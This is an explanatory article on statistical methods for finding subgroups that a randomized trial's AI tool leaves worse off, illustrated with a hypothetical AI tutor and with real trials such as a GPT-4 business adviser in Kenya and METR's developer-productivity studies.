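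*Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (Kuriabov, Tong and Li, 2026) tested honest splitting with eight ways of forming groups in simulated trials of 1,000 people. The 95% intervals contained the true group effect about 91% to 97% of the time. The intervals were less reliable when a group had fewer than 30 people in the part of the data used for estimation.

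Honest splitting makes the intervals wider because only some of the participants count toward each estimate. Alam and colleagues instead use all the data for both steps and shrink differences between people's effects toward zero, assuming that large differences are rare. In their simulations, ordinary regression without shrinkage produced 95% intervals that contained the true effects far less than 95% of the time. With shrinkage, the intervals were generally reliable if the model suited the data, and they were much narrower than those from honest splitting. Letting the data determine the amount of shrinkage worked better than fixing it in advance. Shrinkage reduces false alarms, but it also pulls the estimate for a truly harmed group toward the average.

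### Averaging over many trees

A causal forest is more stable than a single tree because it grows hundreds of trees, each on a different random sample of the participants, with honest splitting inside each sample. It predicts the effect for any combination of traits.

To predict the effect for Tomas, who has low grades and works 20 hours a week, the computer finds his leaf in every tree. If the leaf in one tree holds 20 students from the estimation sample, each gets a weight of 1/20. If the leaf in another tree holds 40, each gets 1/40. A student who shares both leaves with him has an average weight of 0.0375 over the two trees, and one who shares only the larger leaf has 0.0125. With weights averaged over the whole forest:

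predicted effect = weighted average score with the tutor − weighted average score without it

The software first subtracts the part of each score that a student's traits already predict, which reduces noise (Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist, 2026, *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*).

A forest can model gradual changes in the effect, which a single tree would turn into steps, but it doesn't produce a rule that a teacher could apply.

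### Metalearners

Metalearners build predictions of the effect out of ordinary prediction models, which can be of any kind. There are several common designs:

- An S-learner trains a single model to predict scores from traits and from whether the student had the tutor. It then predicts each student's score both ways and subtracts. If the tutor matters much less than the other traits, the model may largely ignore it.
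- A T-learner trains one model on students with the tutor and another on those without it. If the models predict 41 and 51 for Tomas, his predicted effect is −10.
- An X-learner begins with the same two models and uses them to fill in each student's missing score. It then trains further models to predict the resulting differences from students' traits. This helps most when one group is much larger than the other.
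- An R-learner subtracts predictable differences from both the scores and the treatment assignments, and looks for the pattern of effects that best explains what remains. Wang, Ayer and Yang (2025), in *Causal Clustering for Conditional Average Treatment Effects Estimation and Subgroup Discovery*, point out that causal forests build on the same idea.

T-learners can show differences in effect that don't exist, because their two models make different errors. In one simulation by Kuriabov and colleagues, the true effect was 2 points for everyone. The T-learner's predictions were typically wrong by about 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 for an X-learner and 0.2 for a causal forest. When the effect jumped at a cut-off and also changed gradually on either side of it, the X-learner was more accurate than the causal forest.

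In a real trial, nobody knows which of these situations applies. Alam and colleagues fitted six reasonable models to the same survey of 13,059 people and got widely different estimates of how much the effect varied. A prediction that some students will lose 10 points is therefore only a hypothesis until researchers test it on other students.

### Testing the predictions on other students

Generic Machine Learning, the procedure of Chernozhukov and colleagues, provides such a test for any prediction method. It does not require the predictions to be accurate, because it only asks whether they separate people whose average effects really differ. In the tutor trial, the university would proceed as follows:

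1. Randomly split the 800 students into two halves.
2. Use the first half to train a model that predicts the tutor's effect from students' traits. Call a student's predicted effect S.
3. Calculate S for the 400 students in the other half, and use their actual scores to test whether it predicts real differences.
4. Sort these 400 students into fifths by S, and estimate the effect in each fifth by comparing students with and without the tutor.
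5. Compare the traits of the lowest and highest fifths.
6. Repeat everything with, say, 100 different random splits, and report the medians.

For the test in step 3, the university estimates this regression, where p is the share of students with the tutor (here 0.5):

score = baseline + β1·(T − p) + β2·(T − p)·(S − average S) + error

The baseline includes the score that the first half of the data predicts without the tutor. β1 is the average effect, and β2 shows how far the predicted differences are real. If the predictions are perfect, β2 is 1. If they are pure noise, or if the effect is the same for everyone, β2 is 0. Suppose one split gives these results:

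| Students sorted by predicted effect | Average predicted effect | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −13 | −7 |
| Second fifth | −2 | +2 |
| Middle fifth | +4 | +5 |
| Fourth fifth | +8 | +4 |
| Highest fifth | +13 | +6 |

β2 is about 0.5 here, so the model exaggerates differences by a factor of two, but it does find real ones. The estimated effects are more trustworthy than the predictions because they come from students whom the model has not seen. In the lowest fifth, 90% might have low grades and 88% might work long hours, compared with 15% and 40% in the highest fifth. This tells the university where to look, but it does not prove that long hours cause the loss, because they may go along with something the university did not measure.

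The lowest fifth has 80 students, and the 95% interval for its effect runs from −13.6 to −0.4. This is weak evidence of a loss in that fifth. In the Gail–Simon test on all five groups, the smaller of the two sums is 4.4, below the required 6.50. The threshold is that high because any of the five groups could look harmed by chance.

The results of a single split also depend on luck, and a researcher could keep splitting until the results looked right. Researchers can prevent this by taking medians over many splits, but the medians need a correction. If a tested effect were zero, an average of 2.5% of splits would give a p-value below 0.025. Half or more of the splits could therefore fall below 0.025 in at most 5% of trials, so researchers double the median p-value. For the same reason, taking the median lower and upper limits of 95% confidence intervals gives an interval with a guaranteed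 confidence level of only 90%.

Chernozhukov and colleagues found apparent harm with this procedure in a vaccination program in India. The program combined phone credit for parents, reminders, and information passed on by well-connected villagers. On average, it raised the number of children completing their vaccinations by two to three per village per month. In the fifth of villages with the lowest predicted effects, the estimated drop was 8.0 with one prediction method (90% interval 3.8 to 12.0) and 6.3 with another. These villages already had higher vaccination rates, and the researchers suggest that small payments may have weakened parents' own motivation.

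The size of that loss is less certain than the intervals suggest. Only 25 villages received the program, so about 12 were in the testing half of each split and two or three in its lowest fifth. Standard errors based on so few villages are often unreliable.

The procedure can also fail to detect harm. In a trial of small loans in Moroccan villages, the lowest fifth of households lost an estimated 1,227 dirhams of yearly profit. Chernozhukov and colleagues found it reassuring that this loss was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 7,273 to a gain of 5,003. Average profit without the loans was about 9,200, so the data are consistent with severe losses. Whether households fell into the lowest or highest fifth was related mostly to their village and little to their own traits, so a lender could not have used those traits to identify the households at risk.

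In other experiments, the researchers saw apparent differences when they split participants by traits but could not confirm them with this procedure. They estimate from a numerical example that the procedure loses about as much precision as halving the sample would. It suits trials with many measured traits and little prior knowledge, but is unnecessary when researchers have chosen a few groups in advance. Researchers have since applied it to the trial of an AI assistant for Kenyan business owners.

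### Using every participant to test

Imai and Li (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning*, estimate the same group effects without repeating the analysis many times. They use cross-fitting, which divides the participants into several parts and uses each part once as the test data. With five parts, the university would train a model on 640 students, use it to sort the other 160 into fifths, and repeat this for each part until it had sorted everyone.

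All 800 students then contribute to the estimates, so each fifth has 160 students instead of 80. If the lowest fifth still lost 7 points, its 95% interval would narrow to roughly −12 to −2. Imai and Li's uncertainty formula also accounts for the random division into parts. They report that their intervals were less conservative in simulations than those of Chernozhukov and colleagues, though Imai and Li's intervals are strictly valid only in large samples.

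Imai and Li add two tests. One checks whether the effect is the same in every group, and the other checks whether the effects rise in the order the model predicted. Rejecting equal effects, like finding a significant interaction, doesn't show harm, because every group may have gained by a different amount. Researchers still need evidence that some group's effect is below zero.

### Measuring how well a ranking targets the tool

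A university that can withhold the tutor from some students may care less about fixed groups than about whether its ranking puts the right students first. The rank-weighted average treatment effect (RATE), which Yadlowsky and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures this. Researchers rank people by predicted benefit and calculate, for each share q at the top of the ranking:

advantage(q) = average effect in the top share q − average effect for everyone

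RATE is a weighted average of these advantages over all q. It is zero on average if the ranking is no better than chance. One version weights every q equally, and another, the Qini coefficient, gives more weight to larger values of q.

In the table of fifths, the top 20% gain 6 points, 4 more than the overall average of 2. The top 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% gain 3, 3, 2.25 and 0 points more than that average. Weighting these five differences equally gives a RATE of about 2.5 points. If the university instead ranks students by predicted loss, the effect on the first 20% is 9 points below average, and RATE is about −3.3. The second figure is further from zero because the tutor's harm is concentrated in a small group, so researchers looking for harm should rank the people with the worst predictions first.

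A good RATE does not prove that anyone was harmed either. If the tutor's effect were 8 points higher for everyone, every fifth would gain, but RATE would not change. Imai and Li also note that Yadlowsky and colleagues treat the ranking as fixed and leave out the uncertainty from estimating it. Researchers should therefore calculate RATE on people whose data was not used to build the ranking.

### Describing the losers in a readable rule

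Teachers can act on a rule such as "low grades and more than 15 hours of paid work", but not on a forest of 500 decision trees. Recent work tries to combine accurate predictions with short rules. Kuriabov and colleagues train a causal forest, then use its predictions and the trial data to build one small tree. Each leaf of the tree is a group of people, with a short equation for how the effect varies within that group, so the tree does not need extra splits to capture gradual changes.

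Kuriabov and colleagues tested their method on simulated trials in which the true effect was the same for everyone. It returned at most two groups in over 90% of these trials. An ordinary causal tree found false differences in more than half of them, and most other methods did so in nearly every one. They then tested the method on a trial of HIV drugs with 2,139 patients, in which standard interaction tests had found no differences. It reported no subgroups, while competing tree methods reported several.

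This caution can hide harm. In one simulation, the treatment helped half of the people, had no effect on a quarter and lowered the outcomes of the last quarter by 1 point. The method often merged groups with similar effects. If it merged the unaffected quarter with the harmed one, the average loss in the combined group would be only half a point.

In *Learning Subgroups with Maximum Treatment Effects without Causal Heuristics*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) question whether researchers need special causal trees. They fit an ordinary decision tree to predict outcomes, then use separate data to estimate the treatment's effect in each leaf. They argue that this is more stable than estimating effects while growing the tree, because a small leaf may contain too few people from one arm of the trial for such an estimate. They prove that the approach works if the population consists of distinct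 groups, each with uniform outcomes under each treatment.

On 77 datasets with real traits and simulated outcomes, the ordinary tree found the best group of any method 52% of the time. The true effect in its chosen groups averaged 10.5, compared with 7.8 for causal trees. Yang and colleagues searched for the people who gain most, but researchers could reverse the sign of the outcome to look for those who lose most. But an ordinary tree splits wherever outcomes differ, so in the tutor trial it would probably split by earlier grades even if the tutor's effect had nothing to do with them.

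Another approach is to keep the forest and explain its predictions. Patinier and colleagues break each predicted effect into an average, a contribution from each trait and a contribution from each pair of traits. If a forest predicted the tutor's effects perfectly, the result for students with low grades and long hours would be:

−10 = 2 (average) − 4.5 (low grades) − 3 (long hours) − 4.5 (the combination)

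Patinier and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 5,000 people in which the treatment worked only for those with high values of two traits. Their explanation accounted for 91% of the variation in true effects, as much as the forest did, while a straight-line summary accounted for 40%. In a harder simulation, differences in the effect made up only about 1% of the variation in outcomes, and both the forest and the explanation captured about 40% of those differences. An explanation cannot be more reliable than the forest it is based on. They also warn that their method gives no measure of uncertainty and may produce false discoveries in small datasets.

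A trait can explain much of the variation in an effect without separating the people who gain from those who lose. In one survey experiment, asking about "welfare" instead of "assistance to the poor" made people an average of 37 percentage points more likely to say that the government spends too much. Political views explained 52% of the variation in this effect, but the effect differed by only about 5 percentage points between conservatives and liberals.

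The choice of rule also depends on how researchers will use it. Alam and colleagues show that searching for groups with the largest expected squared difference from the average effect can favor groups whose effects are hard to estimate, because uncertainty raises the expected square. They therefore subtract a penalty for how wrong the estimates would be in a follow-up study. They consider a small penalty reasonable when researchers only want ideas to test, and recommend a larger one when the groups will determine who gets a treatment.

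## When should a finding of subgroup harm be believed?

A finding that an AI tool harms some group is most credible if the researchers predicted it, tested few other groups, grouped people by a trait measured before the trial, and saw the same pattern in another trial. Few findings meet all four conditions. Most trials are only large enough to estimate the average effect, and several common ways of forming groups can make a harmless tool look harmful or hide a real loss.

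### Why subgroups need larger trials

Suppose N people take part in a trial, half with the tool and half without it, and their outcomes have a standard deviation of σ. The effect is the difference between two averages, each over N/2 people:

standard error of the overall effect = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

Now split the participants into two equal halves, such as novices and experts. The difference between the effects on novices and experts depends on four averages, each over N/4 people:

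standard error of the subgroup difference = √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the subgroup difference is twice that of the overall effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so researchers need four times as many people to measure the difference as precisely as the overall effect.

Researchers often plan for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true effect is as large as they expect. At the 5% significance level, this requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero. With 800 people, the standard error of the overall effect is 0.07 SD, so the trial has 80% power to detect an effect of 0.2 SD. The other rows use the same formulas.

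| What the trial should detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| Overall effect of 0.2 SD | 800 |
| Effect of 0.2 SD within one half | 1,600 |
| Difference of 0.2 SD between two halves | 3,200 |
| Difference of 0.2 SD between one fifth and the rest | 5,000 |
| Difference of 0.1 SD between two halves | 12,800 |

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, expects most subgroup differences to be about half as large as the average effect, as in the last row. The two halves would then gain 0.15 and 0.25 SD, so one would be left behind but neither would be worse off.

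If a tool harms one half of a trial's participants but still has a positive average effect, the effects on the two halves must differ by more than twice that average. Gelman notes in his 2023 explanation of the rule that a difference exactly twice the average takes no more people to detect than the average does. Suppose novices lose 0.1 SD and experts gain 0.5. About 360 people are enough to detect the difference of 0.6, but detecting the novices' loss takes about 6,400, half of them novices. A trial can thus easily show that two effects differ and still have little chance of showing that one is negative.

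### What a small trial can miss or exaggerate

In the trial with 800 people, the 95% confidence interval for the effect within one half of the participants extends about 0.2 SD on either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero is therefore consistent with a loss of about 0.2 SD, as large as the gain the trial was designed to find. A report of no significant differences between subgroups is weak evidence that no group was left worse off.

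*Modern Causal Inference Approaches to Improve Power for Subgroup Analysis* (D'Alessandro, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the antidepressant citalopram in 95 patients with a first episode of schizophrenia, of whom 52 completed it. The drug seemed to lower depression scores by 0.75 points in patients who had gone untreated for less than 18 weeks (interval −2.55 to 1.05) and to raise them by 1.15 points in the others (−0.66 to 2.95). These effects differ by 1.9 points (roughly −0.6 to 4.4), so the drug may worsen depression in one group or have the same effect on both.

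Significant subgroup differences in small trials, by contrast, tend to be exaggerated. If a trial has 80% power to detect the average effect, and the subgroup difference is half as large, its power to detect that difference is only 10%. The true difference is then 0.7 standard errors, but an estimate must be about 2 standard errors from zero to be significant. In Gelman's simulation, the significant estimates averaged 2.4 standard errors, more than three times the true difference. By the same arithmetic, about 4% of significant estimates would point in the wrong direction.

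Researchers can make estimates more precise by adjusting for traits that predict the outcome. If earlier grades explain half of the variation in exam scores, adjusting for them improves precision about as much as doubling the number of students. D'Alessandro and colleagues also use data from a similar study, but this requires the untestable assumption that patients with the same measured traits would respond alike in both studies.

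Researchers often make small trials look more informative than they are by checking whether each subgroup's effect is significant instead of testing the difference between the effects. Suppose a tool lowers novices' scores by 5 points and experts' by 2, each with a standard error of 2. Only the novices' loss is statistically significant, so a researcher may conclude that the tool harms only novices. But the difference between the losses is 3 points with a standard error of 2.8, which chance could easily produce. The research-methods blog Data Colada lists this mistake among the reasons so many undersized studies seem to find that effects differ. The reason it presents as most likely is that researchers try different splits, such as by the age of a participant's father, until one appears to show a difference.

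### Testing many groups

If a tool has the same effect on everyone, each test for a subgroup difference still has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Checking five traits against four outcomes takes 20 tests. At least one false positive is less likely if the tests overlap, as those for age and years of experience would, than if they are independent.

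The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value must be below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false alarm under 5%. But the trial then needs about 90% more people to keep 80% power to detect a given difference. Holm's method gives the same guarantee with slightly more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It misses fewer real losses, so it suits researchers listing possible harms to test again.

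Pre-registration prevents researchers from choosing groups after seeing the results. Chernozhukov and colleagues note that medical journals and the US Food and Drug Administration require it for subgroups in medical trials. But a finding about a registered group deserves little extra trust if the researchers also registered 20 other groups. Registration mainly lets readers count the tests. This is one reason to check what the researchers in the Kenyan trial had registered before they split business owners by earlier performance.

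*Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, a manual for judging subgroup claims (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020), gives examples of misleading subgroup findings. In a large trial of aspirin, the drug seemed slightly harmful to patients born under Gemini or Libra and helpful to everyone else. The investigators ran that analysis to show that subgroup analyses can mislead, but others have acted on similar findings. An early trial suggested that aspirin prevented strokes in men but not in women, and many doctors withheld it from women for years, until later studies failed to find the difference. In another trial, researchers tested more than 20 traits and concluded that surgery on the neck arteries was less helpful for patients taking low-dose aspirin. A later trial that randomized the dose found the opposite.

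### Regression to the mean

Test scores depend partly on luck, so students who do unusually badly on one test tend to do better on the next. Suppose scores on an earlier and a later test have the same average, 60, and the same spread, and that their correlation is 0.6. Without any tool, students who scored x on the earlier test will on average score:

60 + 0.6 × (x − 60)

Now suppose an AI tutor costs weak students 5 points and adds 5 points to the scores of strong ones.

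| Earlier score | Later score without tutor | Later score with tutor | Effect of tutor | Before-after change with tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 48 | 43 | −5 | +3 |
| 80 | 72 | 77 | +5 | −3 |

A school that looked only at how its tutored students changed would think that the tutor had helped the weak students and harmed the strong ones, when the reverse was true.

Randomization solves this problem. Among students who scored 40 on the same earlier test, chance decided who got the tutor, so the upward drift is the same in both groups and cancels out when they are compared. The tutored students scored 43 and the others scored 48, so the tutor's estimated effect is 43 − 48 = −5.

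Luck in the earlier test still puts some students in the wrong group. Some low scorers were only having a bad day, so if the tutor harms only students who are actually weak, the average loss among low scorers understates the loss among the weak ones.

Sorting people by the outcome itself biases the comparison, even in a randomized trial. Suppose final scores average 60 with an SD of 15, and the tutor adds 5 points to everyone's score. Among students who end up below 50, the average would be about 41.0 without the tutor and 42.1 with it. The apparent gain is only 1.1 points because students who would have scored between 45 and 50 without the tutor now score at least 50 and are no longer counted in the group.

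### Sorting by predicted outcomes

Researchers often want to know how a tool affects people who would do badly without it. If they have no earlier test score, they may use the control group to fit an equation that predicts outcomes from traits, then apply it to everyone and sort people by their predicted outcomes. *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments* (Abadie, Chingos and West, 2018) shows that this can produce large biases, even though the sorting uses only traits measured before the trial.

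The bias arises because each control participant's own outcome helps determine the equation used to sort them. If a control student has bad luck in the exam, the equation predicts lower scores for students with similar traits, which makes that student more likely to land in the lowest group. A tutored student's bad luck does not affect the equation. The lowest group therefore contains too many unlucky control students, and the highest group too many lucky ones.

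Suppose an AI tutor has no effect on scores, and researchers fit an equation that predicts scores from 20 irrelevant traits in 100 control students. By chance, the equation will explain about 20% of the variation in those students' scores. If scores have an SD of 15, control students in the third with the lowest predicted scores will average about 7 points below the overall mean, while tutored students in that third will score about average. The tutor will then seem to raise scores by about 7 points in the bottom third and lower them by about 7 in the top third, so a reader could wrongly conclude that it helps weak students and harms strong ones.

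Abadie and colleagues recommend leaving each control participant's own outcome out of the equation used to sort that participant. Alternatively, researchers can estimate the equation on some control participants, compare outcomes among the rest, and average the results over many random splits. Both methods follow the same principle as honest splitting, and both greatly reduced the bias in realistic tests. The bias is small even without these methods when there are many participants and few traits.

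### Sorting by what people do during the trial

Randomization makes the people given the tool comparable to those not given it at the start of a trial. If researchers then divide participants by something the tool can change, such as hours of study, they may be comparing different kinds of people within each subgroup.

In a university trial, half of the students are diligent. They always finish their exercises and score 70. The other half normally don't finish and score 50. An AI tutor gets half of this second group to finish but changes nobody's score. The average score among students who finish is 70 without the tutor and (2 × 70 + 50) / 3 = 63.3 with it, so the tutor seems to lower finishers' scores by almost 7 points.

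Schandelmaier and colleagues describe a real case from intensive care in which strict control of blood sugar seemed to raise deaths among patients who stayed less than three days and lower them among those who stayed longer. But the treatment shortened stays, so some sicker patients who received it were counted as short-stay patients.

Comparing heavy users of an AI tool with light users can also mislead, because loneliness or poor health may lead people to use a chatbot more. This matters for the findings on heavy chatbot use. Researchers can instead use traits measured before the trial to predict who will become a heavy user, then compare the predicted heavy users in one arm with those in the other.

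Another solution is principal stratification, which *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) describes as grouping people by what they would do under each condition. In the university example, some students would finish either way, some only with the tutor and some in neither case. Nobody can tell which tutored students would have finished anyway, but if the tutor stops nobody from finishing, comparing the two arms shows that these students make up two thirds of tutored finishers. Their average score must therefore lie between 60, the average for the lowest-scoring two thirds of tutored finishers, and 70, the average for the highest-scoring two thirds. The tutor's effect on them is between −10 and 0, which includes the true value of zero.

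### People who drop out or refuse to take part

Dropout can hide harm if the people who are harmed leave the trial. In the earlier tutor trial with 800 students, the tutor raises the average score from 60 to 62 but lowers the scores of students with low grades and long working hours. About 80 of these students get the tutor and would score 41 with it. If half of the 80 drop out before the exam, the remaining tutored students average 64.3, and the apparent gain rises from 2 points to 4.3.

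Dropout can also make a helpful tool look harmful, as two trials of programmers by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, show. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first, described earlier, in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI. The developers listed tasks from their own projects and forecast how long they would take. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to save 24% of their time, and even afterwards they thought it had saved 20%. People slowed down by a tool may therefore not notice.

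The trial had about 15 tasks per developer, too few to show much about which developers lost time. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found signs that it was worse on tasks the developers knew well, but warned that their trial was too small for so many comparisons.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new ones were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). If AI affected both groups equally, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about a third of the time.

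METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Losing people and tasks before random assignment doesn't bias the comparison for those that remain, but it leaves out the cases in which AI would probably have helped most. The trial may therefore overstate how often developers are worse off with AI.

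Tasks abandoned after random assignment bias the comparison. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Suppose half of all tasks take 2 hours either way, and the other half take 10 hours without AI and 5 with it. If developers abandon every 10-hour task, the finished tasks average 2 hours without AI and 3.5 with it. AI then seems to make tasks take 75% longer, although it slowed none of them.

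*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates that the overall speedup would rise from about 6% to 20% under deliberately optimistic assumptions about the missing developers and tasks. METR is considering assigning AI by developer instead of by task, which would stop developers from picking tasks but would probably make more of them refuse to take part.

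### When the tool affects the control group

When researchers compare two trial arms, they assume that giving the tool to one person doesn't change anyone else's outcome. Paskov and colleagues warn that this assumption often fails in classrooms and workplaces, where people share what they learn. If an AI tutor raises every user's score by 5 points, but students with low grades who didn't get it gain 4 points from friends who did, the estimated effect for that group is only 1 point. The tutor would seem to help them little, even though it helped them as much as other students.

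Spillovers can also be harmful. If a teacher grades on a curve, tutored students push down the grades of untutored students, and the gap between the two groups overstates the benefit. Researchers can limit spillovers by assigning whole classes or offices to the same condition, although they then need more participants.

Some experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest removing control participants who use AI against the rules, but this could make the tool seem harmful. The people removed may be the ones who struggle most without AI, while similar people stay in the arm given the tool, so the control group would look too capable.

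### The outcome scale and the traits behind a trait

Whether an effect varies can depend on how researchers express it. If an AI assistant cuts everyone's working time by 10%, someone who takes 60 minutes to do a task saves 6 minutes, and someone who takes 20 minutes saves 2. The effect is the same in percentages, but in minutes it is three times as large for the slower worker. Schandelmaier and colleagues cite a diabetes prevention program that lowered risk by a similar proportion in all groups but prevented many more cases among people at high risk.

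For yes/no outcomes, a loss in a subgroup is a loss on both an absolute and a relative scale. For an outcome such as revenue, the sign of a subgroup's average effect can depend on the scale. If one shop's revenue rises from 100 to 200 and another's falls from 100 to 40, their average revenue rises by 20%. Researchers who analyze the logarithm of revenue, which gives equal weight to equal percentage changes, would report an 11% fall. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

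A trait may also stand in for another one that researchers didn't consider. Suppose an AI tutor lowers scores by 10 points for students who work long hours and raises them by 5 points for everyone else, regardless of age. If 80% of older students and 20% of younger ones work long hours, the average effect is −7 points for older students and +2 for younger ones. A university that withheld the tutor from older students would deny it to some who would benefit and still give it to some younger students whose scores would fall.

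Randomizing access to the tutor doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't randomize students' ages. If the university includes both age and working hours in a regression, the apparent role of age should disappear, but this requires a large trial and a record of students' working hours. Differences by age or education in AI trials may similarly reflect skill in using AI, which Paskov and colleagues recommend measuring.

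### A checklist for subgroup claims

The ICEMAN checklist covers many of these concerns. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020) reduced 36 criteria from earlier publications to five questions for assessing a single trial, as described in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*. The questions apply only to traits measured before or at randomization, or to fixed traits such as age.

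| Question | Most credible answer | Least credible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did researchers predict the direction of the difference? | Yes, in a protocol written beforehand | No, or they predicted the opposite |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | Yes, such as a significant difference in a related trial | No, it points the other way |
| Could chance explain it? | p-value for the difference of 0.005 or less | p-value above 0.05 |
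| Did they test few traits? | Three or fewer according to a protocol, or they corrected for the number | More than ten, with no correction |
| If the trait is a number, did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | Yes, they used its full range | No, they chose the cut-off that gave the largest difference |

Each question also has two intermediate answers. One answer from the last column normally limits a claim to moderate credibility, and two limit it to low. Low credibility means a probability of about 25–50% that the difference is real, and moderate credibility means 50–75%.

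The manual applies the checklist to a drug for injured patients with heavy bleeding. The drug cut deaths from bleeding by 32% when given within an hour, but seemed to raise them by 44% when given after more than three hours. The p-value for the difference was below 0.0001, and the researchers had registered the time periods in advance. The claim still gets only a moderate rating, mainly because no earlier trial had shown the same pattern.

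Schandelmaier and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are arbitrary. They also doubt that anyone can fully validate the ratings, because researchers rarely try to replicate subgroup findings. Even a high rating means only that the effects probably differ.

The checklist may also be too strict for groups found by a computer search. In the earlier tutor trial, honest splitting confirmed a loss of 9 points among students with low grades and long working hours. If everyone else gained 5 points, the p-value for the difference between the two groups would be about 0.0002. But nobody predicted the result before the trial, and the computer chose the 15-hour cut-off, so the claim would get a low rating on the checklist at best.

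For claims with low credibility, the manual recommends using the overall effect for every subgroup while noting the uncertainty. The university would then give these students the tutor because it adds 2 points on average. But if they have a 25% chance of losing 9 points and a 75% chance of gaining 2, their expected result is a loss of 0.75 points. Evidence that doesn't establish harm can therefore still justify withholding a tool until another trial has tested it.

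## Which workers and businesses do worse with AI help?

In a trial with small businesses in Kenya, weak performers did worse with AI advice. In an experiment at Alibaba, by contrast, the lowest-rated customer-service agents gained from an AI assistant, and the highest-rated ones appeared to do worse. Among management consultants, the harm depended on the task. The evidence of harm is stronger in the Kenyan trial than in the Alibaba experiment, but neither directly tested why some people did worse.

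### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

The working paper *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 640 owners of businesses ranging from poultry farms to fast-food joints. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. The researchers recruited the owners through Facebook, surveyed them three times, and then randomly chose 322 to get an adviser based on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Owners sent it questions over WhatsApp. It usually replied with three to five suggestions, and owners could type a number to learn more about any of them.

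The other 318 owners got business guides from the International Labour Organization as a placebo, so that owners with the adviser would not report better results just because only they had received help. Such guides have rarely had any effect in earlier studies, and only one of the 640 owners mentioned them when describing changes to the business.

The main outcome was an index of weekly and monthly revenues and profits, which owners reported in four surveys over the next two months. Almost all (97%) completed every survey, so dropout is unlikely to explain the results. The researchers had preregistered a comparison of owners above and below the median for earlier performance. The table shows their estimates from the working paper, in standard deviations. In the last column, they limited the influence of unusually large businesses more strictly.

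| Owners | Effect of access | 95% interval | p-value | Effect with stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | 0.34 | −0.01 |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 0.007 | −0.13 |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 0.07 | +0.10 |
| Difference between halves | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | 0.013 | 0.23 |

The interval for the difference comes from Otis and colleagues' February 2024 draft, because the later copy misprints it.

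The working paper estimates that the weaker half lost about 8% of revenue or profit and the stronger half gained about 15%. The version published in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% and a possible gain of over 15%. Its estimate of the difference between the halves is smaller, at just over 0.20 SD.

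The loss is better established than the gain, because the interval for the stronger half includes zero. The journal version's abstract therefore states only that strong performers "may have benefited", but *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026), a summary for managers, presents the 15% gain as a fact.

### How far to trust the Kenyan result

Regression to the mean cannot explain the loss, because the researchers split both arms of the trial by the same earlier surveys. Besides earlier performance, they registered only two traits to test, gender and earlier use of ChatGPT, and found no detectable difference in effect by either. In the online appendix to the journal version, Otis and colleagues correct for multiple tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg method. The correction raises the p-value to 0.03 for the difference by earlier performance and to 0.02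 for the weaker half's loss.

There are also reasons for doubt. Earlier AI experiments had mostly found that weak performers gained most, so the claim would have moderate credibility at best under the ICEMAN checklist. The results were weakest when the researchers analyzed revenues and profits on a scale similar to a logarithm, which they consider unsuitable because it gives too much weight to differences between businesses that earn almost nothing.

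The working paper also uses Generic Machine Learning to sort owners by the adviser's predicted effect on their performance. Access to the adviser lowered performance by 0.27 SD (interval −0.43 to −0.12) in the half with the lower predicted effects and raised it by 0.35 SD (0.14 to 0.56) in the other half. The two halves had similar shares of women and of owners who had used ChatGPT before.

Strong performers were 34 percentage points more common in the half that gained than in the half that lost. If the halves were equal in size, about a third of the owners in the losing half had been strong performers. Earlier performance therefore predicts only part of the harm, and a program that withheld the adviser from weak performers would still give it to many owners it might harm. This analysis is not in the contents list of the journal version's online appendix, so the registered comparison deserves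 more weight.

### What the weaker owners did with the advice

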